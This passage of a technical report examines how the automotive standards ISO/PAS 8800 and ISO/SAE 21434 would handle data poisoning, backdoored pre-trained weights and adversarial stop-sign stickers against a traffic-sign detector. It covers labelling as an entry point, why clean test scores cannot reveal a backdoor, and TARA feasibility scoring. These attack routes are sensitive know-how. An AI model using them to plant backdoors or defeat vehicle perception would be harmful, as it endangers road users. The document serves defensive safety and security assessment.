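The attack needed no false labels, because the frames that the model learned to predict were genuine recordings. Scores on clean data again improved slightly. But the backdoor was not perfectly selective. A rider in blue set it off in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so a tester who tried many kinds of cyclist might notice a problem without knowing the exact trigger. Shuai and colleagues measured planned paths, not collisions, and like Wang, Liang and colleagues, they leave defences to future work.

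### What clause 11 requires

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 deals with data. Its requirements appear in Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example about a traffic-sign detector from the British standards body BSI. Developers must define a dataset lifecycle, from collecting the data to maintaining it. They must also carry out a dataset safety analysis, which identifies possible flaws in the data, their root causes and whether they could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. Finally, they must write dataset requirements with countermeasures against those flaws, and trace each one to the AI system's safety requirements. The safety analysis is the longest part of the clause, at about six of sixteen pages in ISO's final draft.

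Poisoning fits this wording, because a poisoned image is a flaw in the data that has a root cause and could lead to a missed stop sign. A developer who thought of poisoning would have to specify a countermeasure. But the requirements that Hawkins lists do not mention tampering, and he does not consider an attacker in his example. He derives his data requirements from four criteria: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. A poisoned picture can come from a suitable camera, show a relevant sign and help to balance the classes. Only the accuracy criterion could exclude it, and pictures like those in the second attack by Han and colleagues would meet that criterion too.

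### Entry points in the sign detector's data

The detector in the example learns from about 52,000 images of German roads, which show 43 classes of sign. An attacker who poisoned 260 of them would alter 0.5% of the set, slightly less than the smallest share that Han and colleagues tested. Lane-detection results don't show whether 260 images would be enough for a sign detector. The attacks of 2026 used at least 2.5%, which would be 1,300 images here.

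The most obvious entry point is labelling, which people do largely by hand. Han and colleagues warn that developers often hire outside companies for this work, so a dishonest supplier could poison the data. In Hawkins's example, staff check a random sample of the labelled images, but Hawkins doesn't give its size. A sample of 100 would miss all 260 poisoned images about 61% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 would miss them less than 1% of the time. Even a large sample helps only if the reviewer recognises an attack, and a single stop sign labelled as a speed limit looks like an ordinary mistake, which the reviewer would probably correct without investigating further.

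An attacker who had tampered with the image generator could also add a trigger to many training pictures at once. The developers add artificial images because the set has too few pictures of heavy rain. They use generative AI for rain and glare, and a simple mathematical model for fog. Staff again check a random sample, this time for relevance and accuracy.

The developers also start from the weights of a model that had worked in an autonomous truck. Weights are the numbers a network has learned, and reusing them saves training time. If the truck's model had a backdoor, the detector might inherit it even if every image in the new project were clean. Hawkins justifies the reuse by the similarity of the driving scenes, and his example includes no check of the truck's training data.

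### Why a high test score proves nothing

Hawkins's developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal tests. If the 260 poisoned images are already in the set, about 52 of them end up in the test data with their wrong labels. The test then counts a backdoored model's wrong answers on these images as correct because they match the labels, and counts a clean model's right answers as errors. The developers train many candidate models and choose among them by their test results, so models that have learned the backdoor have a slight advantage.

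| Test images | Effect on the score of a backdoored model |
|---|---|
| No trigger | None |
| Trigger, with the attacker's label | Counts the wrong answer as correct |
| Trigger, with the correct label | Reveals the error |

People who had no part in development create the separate verification set. This is good practice, and it should keep the attacker's labels out. It also keeps the trigger out, unless one of them happens to photograph it. The value of the resulting score as evidence follows from Bayes' rule:

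odds of a backdoor after the test = odds before the test × P(score if backdoored) / P(score if clean)

If backdoored and clean models are equally likely to reach a given score on clean images, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same. This holds whether the score is 90% or 99.9%, and however many clean images are used. Tests in rain and fog have the same limit unless they happen to include the trigger.

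A requirement outside clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 is a better starting point for finding backdoors. According to Hawkins, verification has to provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". A backdoor is unintended functionality from the developer's point of view, so a strict assessor could ask what the developer did to look for one, though the example describes no such search.

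### What ISO/SAE 21434 adds

ISO/SAE 21434 covers the people and tools involved more fully. An unofficial Chinese compilation of its provisions, *ISO SAE 21434-2021 要求、建议、允许(RQ、RC、PM)整理*, includes a duty to evaluate whether a supplier can work to the standard. Customer and supplier must also agree who does which cybersecurity work and what information they share. These duties matter for type approval because, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to show that it manages its supply chain effectively. A carmaker could use its agreement with a labelling company to require a record of who changed each label.

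Companies must also manage any tool that can influence a component's cybersecurity, including labelling software, image generators and the function that shrinks images. ISO/SAE 21434 protects the development environment less strongly, because it only recommends that companies keep work products under an information security management system. It defines work products as the results of cybersecurity activities, which covers a threat analysis but not a folder of road images. Access controls would in any case do little against a labeller who has permission to change the labels.

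Whether the standard protects training data therefore depends largely on whether a company counts it as an asset. The standard defines an asset broadly, as an "object that has value, or contributes to value". A training set qualifies because it contributes to the value of the detector and tampering with it could cause a crash. Pavlitska and colleagues rated data poisoning in their TARA, which shows that the method can cover it.

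However, the scope of the standard makes it easy to leave out the data. NewTec, an engineering firm, notes that the standard does not apply to systems outside the vehicle, such as servers for remote diagnostics. Training images also stay on servers outside the vehicle. *Defining the appropriate TARA scope*, part of a Packt handbook, warns engineers against analysing only the vehicle in operation, but its own list of phases, from production to decommissioning, omits development, when the data is labelled. VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), a German car industry template for dividing work with suppliers, lists threat analyses and evidence of tool management among the items for clauses 5 to 9, but no dataset or trained model.

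The case for protecting pre-trained weights is stronger, since they end up in the car as part of its software. The standard requires a reuse analysis when a company moves a component to a new operational environment, and moving a model from a truck to a car appears to qualify. The company has to examine the security implications and identify missing documents, which should at least lead it to ask who trained the weights and on what data. But the documents would reveal a backdoor only if the truck's developers had already found it. Otherwise, someone has to test the weights to find it. The standard recommends testing components for unidentified weaknesses, and a company that skips these tests has to give a reason.

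## How would the two standards be applied to one traffic-sign detector?

Hawkins's worked example includes safety requirements and robustness tests for a traffic-sign detector, so it shows how a developer would use ISO/PAS 8800. A TARA of the same detector can follow the steps in ISO/SAE 21434 and use its example scores.

### Requirements and tests under ISO/PAS 8800

The safety requirements start from the number of stop signs that a vehicle may acceptably miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this number with the expected number of signs, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance to work out how well the detector has to perform. In Hawkins's example, it must correctly detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and limit false detections. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres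 in 5.8 seconds, so a camera running at 30 frames per second would capture about 173 frames, and the requirement would allow the detector to miss the sign in eight of them.

The developers then turn these requirements into a target mean average precision of at least 0.90 for the model. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the real signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well it locates them.

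The model has to reach this target under a range of conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

These levels form 1,728 combinations. One picture of each of the 43 sign classes in every combination would take 74,304 images, more than the 52,000 in the dataset. Some combinations can't occur, but covering even the natural conditions is hard.

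These conditions do not include attacks, but Hawkins says his example leaves out some requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, so the full document may still cover attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 lists robustness among the safety-related properties of an AI system and recommends robustness testing. A developer who tests only against weather and wear could reasonably claim to have followed that recommendation.

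### Why stickers can pass as minor damage

A stop sign with a few stickers on it fits the "minor damage" level, which Hawkins does not define further, so the robustness requirement appears to cover it. The tests would probably still miss an attack that uses stickers, because a tester would collect signs that are scratched, faded or covered in ordinary graffiti.

If the detector reads 500 such signs without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.6% of signs damaged in the same ways. As with random noise, this result is poor evidence about deliberate attacks, even though a sign with graffiti-like stickers such as those of Eykholt and colleagues would look much like the 500 test signs.

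Even if the test set includes an attacked sign, averaging can hide the failure. For example, a detector might score 97% on 999 ordinary signs and 0% on one stickered sign, with the same number of frames for each sign. If the testers pool the frames, its overall score is 96.9%, which still meets the 95% requirement.

Formal verification has a similar limit. Hawkins's developers use the tool DeepCert to find how much haze the model can tolerate, and the chosen model keeps a mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze setting of 0.5. This haze changes the whole picture predictably, and a single number controls its strength. Stickers can differ in shape, colour and position, so a guarantee for haze does not extend to them.

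ISO/PAS 8800 gives a careful developer a way to include attacks. According to Hawkins, developers have to derive test cases with an appropriate combination of established methods, one of which is guessing likely errors from knowledge or experience. Anyone who knows the research on stop signs could guess this error. If the detector failed the test, the developers would have to report that it meets its requirements in only part of its input space, and the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle could add a safeguard.

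### The same detector in a TARA

A TARA starts with what an attacker might want to compromise. The steps below apply the account of ISO/SAE 21434 in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) to the stickered stop sign.

1. **Asset:** the detector's output, which has to be correct for the car to stop.
2. **Threat scenario:** an attacker alters a stop sign so that the detector misses it or reads it as something else.
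3. **Impact:** the car enters a junction without stopping. The possible ratings are negligible, moderate, major and severe, and a potentially fatal collision is severe.
4. **Attack path:** the attacker trains a substitute model, computes a pattern that fools it, prints the pattern and sticks it on the sign.
5. **Feasibility:** the team rates how easy this path is, from very low to high.
6. **Risk:** the team combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
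7. **Treatment:** the manufacturer avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk.

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility but gives three examples in an annex. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou list the point values. Those values give the following result for an expert attacker who needs up to a month, has easy access to the sign and uses an ordinary printer.

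| Factor | Pattern from a substitute model works | Attacker needs the car's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: up to one month | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise: expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge: public or confidential | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity: easy | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment: standard | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **18** |
| **Feasibility** | **High** | **Medium** |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The rating therefore depends on whether an adversarial pattern transfers between models. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) reports a similar dependence for an attack on a car's internal signals. A version that needs only public knowledge scores 8 (high), while one that needs confidential design data, more time and more expertise scores 21 (low).

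For the stop sign, the difference affects the feasibility rating more than the final risk. With major impact, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives a risk of 4 at high feasibility, and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives 3 at medium feasibility. Severe impact raises these values to 5 and 4. A manufacturer would have good reason to reduce either of those risks, so it should act whether or not the attack transfers.

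The evidence on transfer is mixed. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, most patterns from substitute models failed on production cars. But none of the five factors measures how often an attack succeeds, so one that is easy to attempt but usually fails can still be rated highly feasible. The team can only allow for failed attempts indirectly, by assuming that the attacker needs more time. Breier and Hou add that the standard suggests using the highest feasibility rating when several paths lead to the same threat. One pattern that transfers is therefore enough to make the overall rating high.

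### How much the scores depend on assumptions

Small changes in the assumptions can change the rating substantially. An attack that takes up to one month scores 4 for time, while one that takes longer, up to six months, scores 17. If the attacker in the first column needed two months instead of one, the total would rise from 11 to 24 and feasibility would fall from high to low.

Publication, by contrast, lowers the total to 1, because someone who downloads a pattern that already works on a particular car needs a day, a printer and no expertise. Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks by what someone copying a known attack would need, and giving a product no credit for resistance that nobody has demonstrated. Both rules would suit adversarial stickers, because copying a pattern is easier than copying most hardware attacks. An attacker can also buy the same type of car and test patterns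 on it in private, so keeping the detection model secret offers limited protection.

The choice of rating method can matter even more. One of the standard's other two example methods considers only the attacker's route, and rates every attack that requires physical access as having very low feasibility. Breier and Hou show that the third, which uses a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities, always gives such attacks the same rating. It is unclear whether placing a sticker on a sign counts as physical access, since the attacker touches the sign but not the car. A team that decides it does would get a risk value of 2 for severe impact, while the points method gives 5 for the same sticker.

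An attacker could also remove the stop sign, which takes a few minutes and no knowledge of AI. Breier and Hou argue that a sophisticated attack adds nothing to the risk if an easier one has all the same consequences. Here the consequences differ slightly, because a missing sign affects every driver and somebody will probably report it, while a stickered sign still works for people and may stay up for weeks. Even so, the easier attack is a reason to prefer defences that handle both, such as a stored map of stop signs.

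### Ratings by other researchers

The HARA and TARA by Pavlitska and colleagues begin with the same description of the system, a camera-based perception module in a car with level 3 automation or above, and of what it has to do. The HARA then identifies hazards and sets safety goals, while the TARA identifies threats and chooses treatments. The researchers applied the workflow to five limitations of neural networks, including poor generalisation and lack of robustness. They rated five of nine threats as high risk, and three of those five come from lack of robustness:

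| Threat | Feasibility and reason | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A crafted object in the scene corrupts the sensor data | Medium: physical access | Robust training, detection |
| Manipulated images poison the training data | High: easy injection | Monitoring the dataset's integrity |
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the model see an empty road | Medium: physical proximity | Testing physical robustness, adversarial training |

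The joint workflow is useful because both teams have to agree on what they are analysing. The ratings are weaker evidence. Pavlitska and colleagues justify each one in a few words instead of scoring it with points, and acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement, not on incident data or the views of several experts. They aimed to find areas that deserve closer study. The rating for poisoning is especially open to question, since an outsider would first need access to the data or its supply chain. Pavlitska and colleagues also list the training pipeline as an asset but set it aside as not directly affected by the limitations of neural networks, although poisoning works through it.

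Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, took a broader approach, reviewing more than 170 papers on adversarial examples, backdoors, privacy breaches and model copying, and rating attacks by exposure and severity. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that this was not a complete TARA. But Grosse and Alahi identify missing evidence that a TARA would need, and call for more realistic evaluations and more research on transfer between models, attacks during training and effects on whole systems.

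Other assessments disagree about how serious a threat stickers are. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) rated the camera attacks in 35 papers with criteria from ISO/SAE 21434. It gave the stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues a risk of 2 out of 5, because the attack required expertise and full access to the model. It gave a 5 to several attacks that used projected light or lasers and needed no knowledge of the model. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) ranked eight types of attack by how likely people are to use them in real life. Printed images, patches and camouflage stickers ranked highest.

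These results are compatible if the first assessment describes the original experiment and the second describes what an ordinary attacker would try, but a manufacturer still has to choose one rating. Breier and Hou cite industry criticism that the points method gives inconsistent results. They also cite a study of machine-learning models in automated driving, which concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

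### Objections to the division of work

One objection to using ISO/SAE 21434 for such attacks is that engineers cannot patch a model the way they patch ordinary software. A software flaw is often confined to a few lines of code, while a model's sensitivity is spread across millions of learned numbers. Retraining against one sticker pattern may leave others effective, and developers have to test the retrained model under every condition in the safety requirements. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that the weakness may be inherent in how these models work, not just due to poor training.

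This is a good argument against expecting a complete fix, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not require one. A manufacturer can reduce the risk with a safeguard elsewhere in the car. It can also retain the risk, but if that decision rests on assumptions, it must record its reasons. For example, the manufacturer might assume that no pattern transfers to the production model, and would have to reconsider if somebody published one that does.

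ISO/SAE 21434 allows a team to analyse the road sign, although its scope is limited to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces. The asset in the TARA is the detector's output, which is inside the car, and the attack reaches it through the camera. Kühr and colleagues applied the standard this way and recorded the physical world as the entry point for most of the attacks. A team that only looks for intruders in the car's networks could easily overlook the sign.

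The most serious problem is that each team may leave defence against the attack to the other. In Hawkins's example, no step brings the results of a TARA into the detector's requirements. Security engineers may in turn regard the model's accuracy as the AI team's responsibility. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) warns that existing vehicle cybersecurity standards may not apply to AI components, and proposes separate security audits for them. The gap may also go unnoticed during type approval. An EU risk assessment by the NIS Cooperation Group (2026) found that the current approval rules address many of the main risks to connected and automated vehicles but cannot cover all of them.

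A manufacturer could close this gap without waiting for a new standard. The security team would turn the result of its TARA into a measurable requirement and pass it to the AI team. For example, the detector might have to recognise a stop sign in a set percentage of frames when stickers cover up to 10% of the sign, even if the attacker designed the stickers with full access to the model. The AI team could then test the detector against this requirement alongside those for rain and fog, and include the result in the assurance argument.

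### Defences in current tests

Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, greatly reduced errors in early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues but did not remove the weakness. It protects best against attacks like those used in training. It also often lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, so a sign detector that only just reaches 0.90 could fall below that level.

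Sensor fusion combines several sources of information, so an attacker has to fool more than one of them. It helps less with signs than with obstacles, because lidar and radar cannot reliably read signs. A map is a better second source, though it may lack temporary signs. In the Karlsruhe traffic-light tests, cross-checks between sources stopped several attacks but sometimes worked too late for a safe stop. Digital signals from roadside equipment are another possible source, but Kühr and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored their security benefit.

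Better cameras can defeat some attacks before the image reaches the model. When Kühr and colleagues pointed a laser at a camera, the detector no longer detected a stop sign. After they switched on high dynamic range imaging, which captures very bright and very dark areas together, it detected the sign again with a confidence of 0.99. But the laser also made the detector mistake a building for a train, and that error remained with high dynamic range on, at a confidence of 0.97. The test covered only one scene, and its result can't be extended to stickers, because they do not overload the camera.

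Runtime detection looks for signs of an attack while the car is driving. The image pre-processing in Hawkins's example can already reject pictures that are too dark or noisy, which might catch a blinded camera. A sign altered with stickers still produces a good picture, so detecting it takes a more specialised check. False alarms are a problem for such a check because attacks are rare. If one sign in 100,000 carried an attack and the check wrongly flagged 1% of normal signs, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. The car would need a response that is safe to use often, such as slowing down slightly and checking the map, since braking hard each time would cause accidents.

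Grosse and Alahi list effective defences among the areas that need more research. Until better evidence exists, a manufacturer should not lower the feasibility score just because its detector has a defence. It should first test that defence against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

### Documents meant to fill the gap

Two documents from the group behind ISO/SAE 21434 would make the TARA more precise. One of them, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, develops the cybersecurity assurance levels and introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating that an attack should have once defences are in place. If the target for the stop sign were "low", the defences would have to raise the attacker's total from 11 to at least 20. Making the attacker obtain confidential knowledge would add only 7 points, so the manufacturer would need another defence as well. However, GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475*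 (2025) describes this part of the draft as informative, which means that manufacturers need not use it.

ISO/SAE TR 8477 is meant to give guidance on cybersecurity testing, because the testing requirements in ISO/SAE 21434 are very general. Wooderson (2025) says in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* that TR 8477 will focus on objectives rather than particular solutions, so it may not describe a test with adversarial stickers.

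He expected both documents in the first quarter of 2026, but they have taken longer. The German standards body DIN lists the draft of PAS 8475, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity Assurance Levels* (2026), with a July 2026 edition date, and Breier and Hou described it in October as under publication. In May, DIN still listed ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity verification and validation*, the future TR 8477, as a draft.

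ISO/TS 5083:2025, on automated driving, is already available. It replaced ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), which covered safety and cybersecurity by design for cars at levels 3 and 4. According to PlaxidityX's *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety*, the new document requires a TARA to support the safety argument. This requirement would connect the two teams, but PlaxidityX sells TARA software and has an interest in this reading.

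The general AI standards deal with attacks more directly. ISO/IEC 27090 was still a draft in 2025. ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, on functional safety and AI, is to cover in general terms how security threats affect safety. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) listed it in February as a newly registered project.

The European draft prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, comes closest to providing the test missing from the sign detector's example. It has clauses on choosing relevant adversarial attacks, designing tests, stating how much the attacker knows and setting acceptance criteria. It also allows for the fact that developers cannot eliminate all AI-specific risks. The draft went out for public comment in May 2026 and is listed for publication in January 2027. It supports the EU's AI Act, which largely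 leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation, so carmakers would probably use it voluntarily unless the EU adds similar requirements to its vehicle rules.
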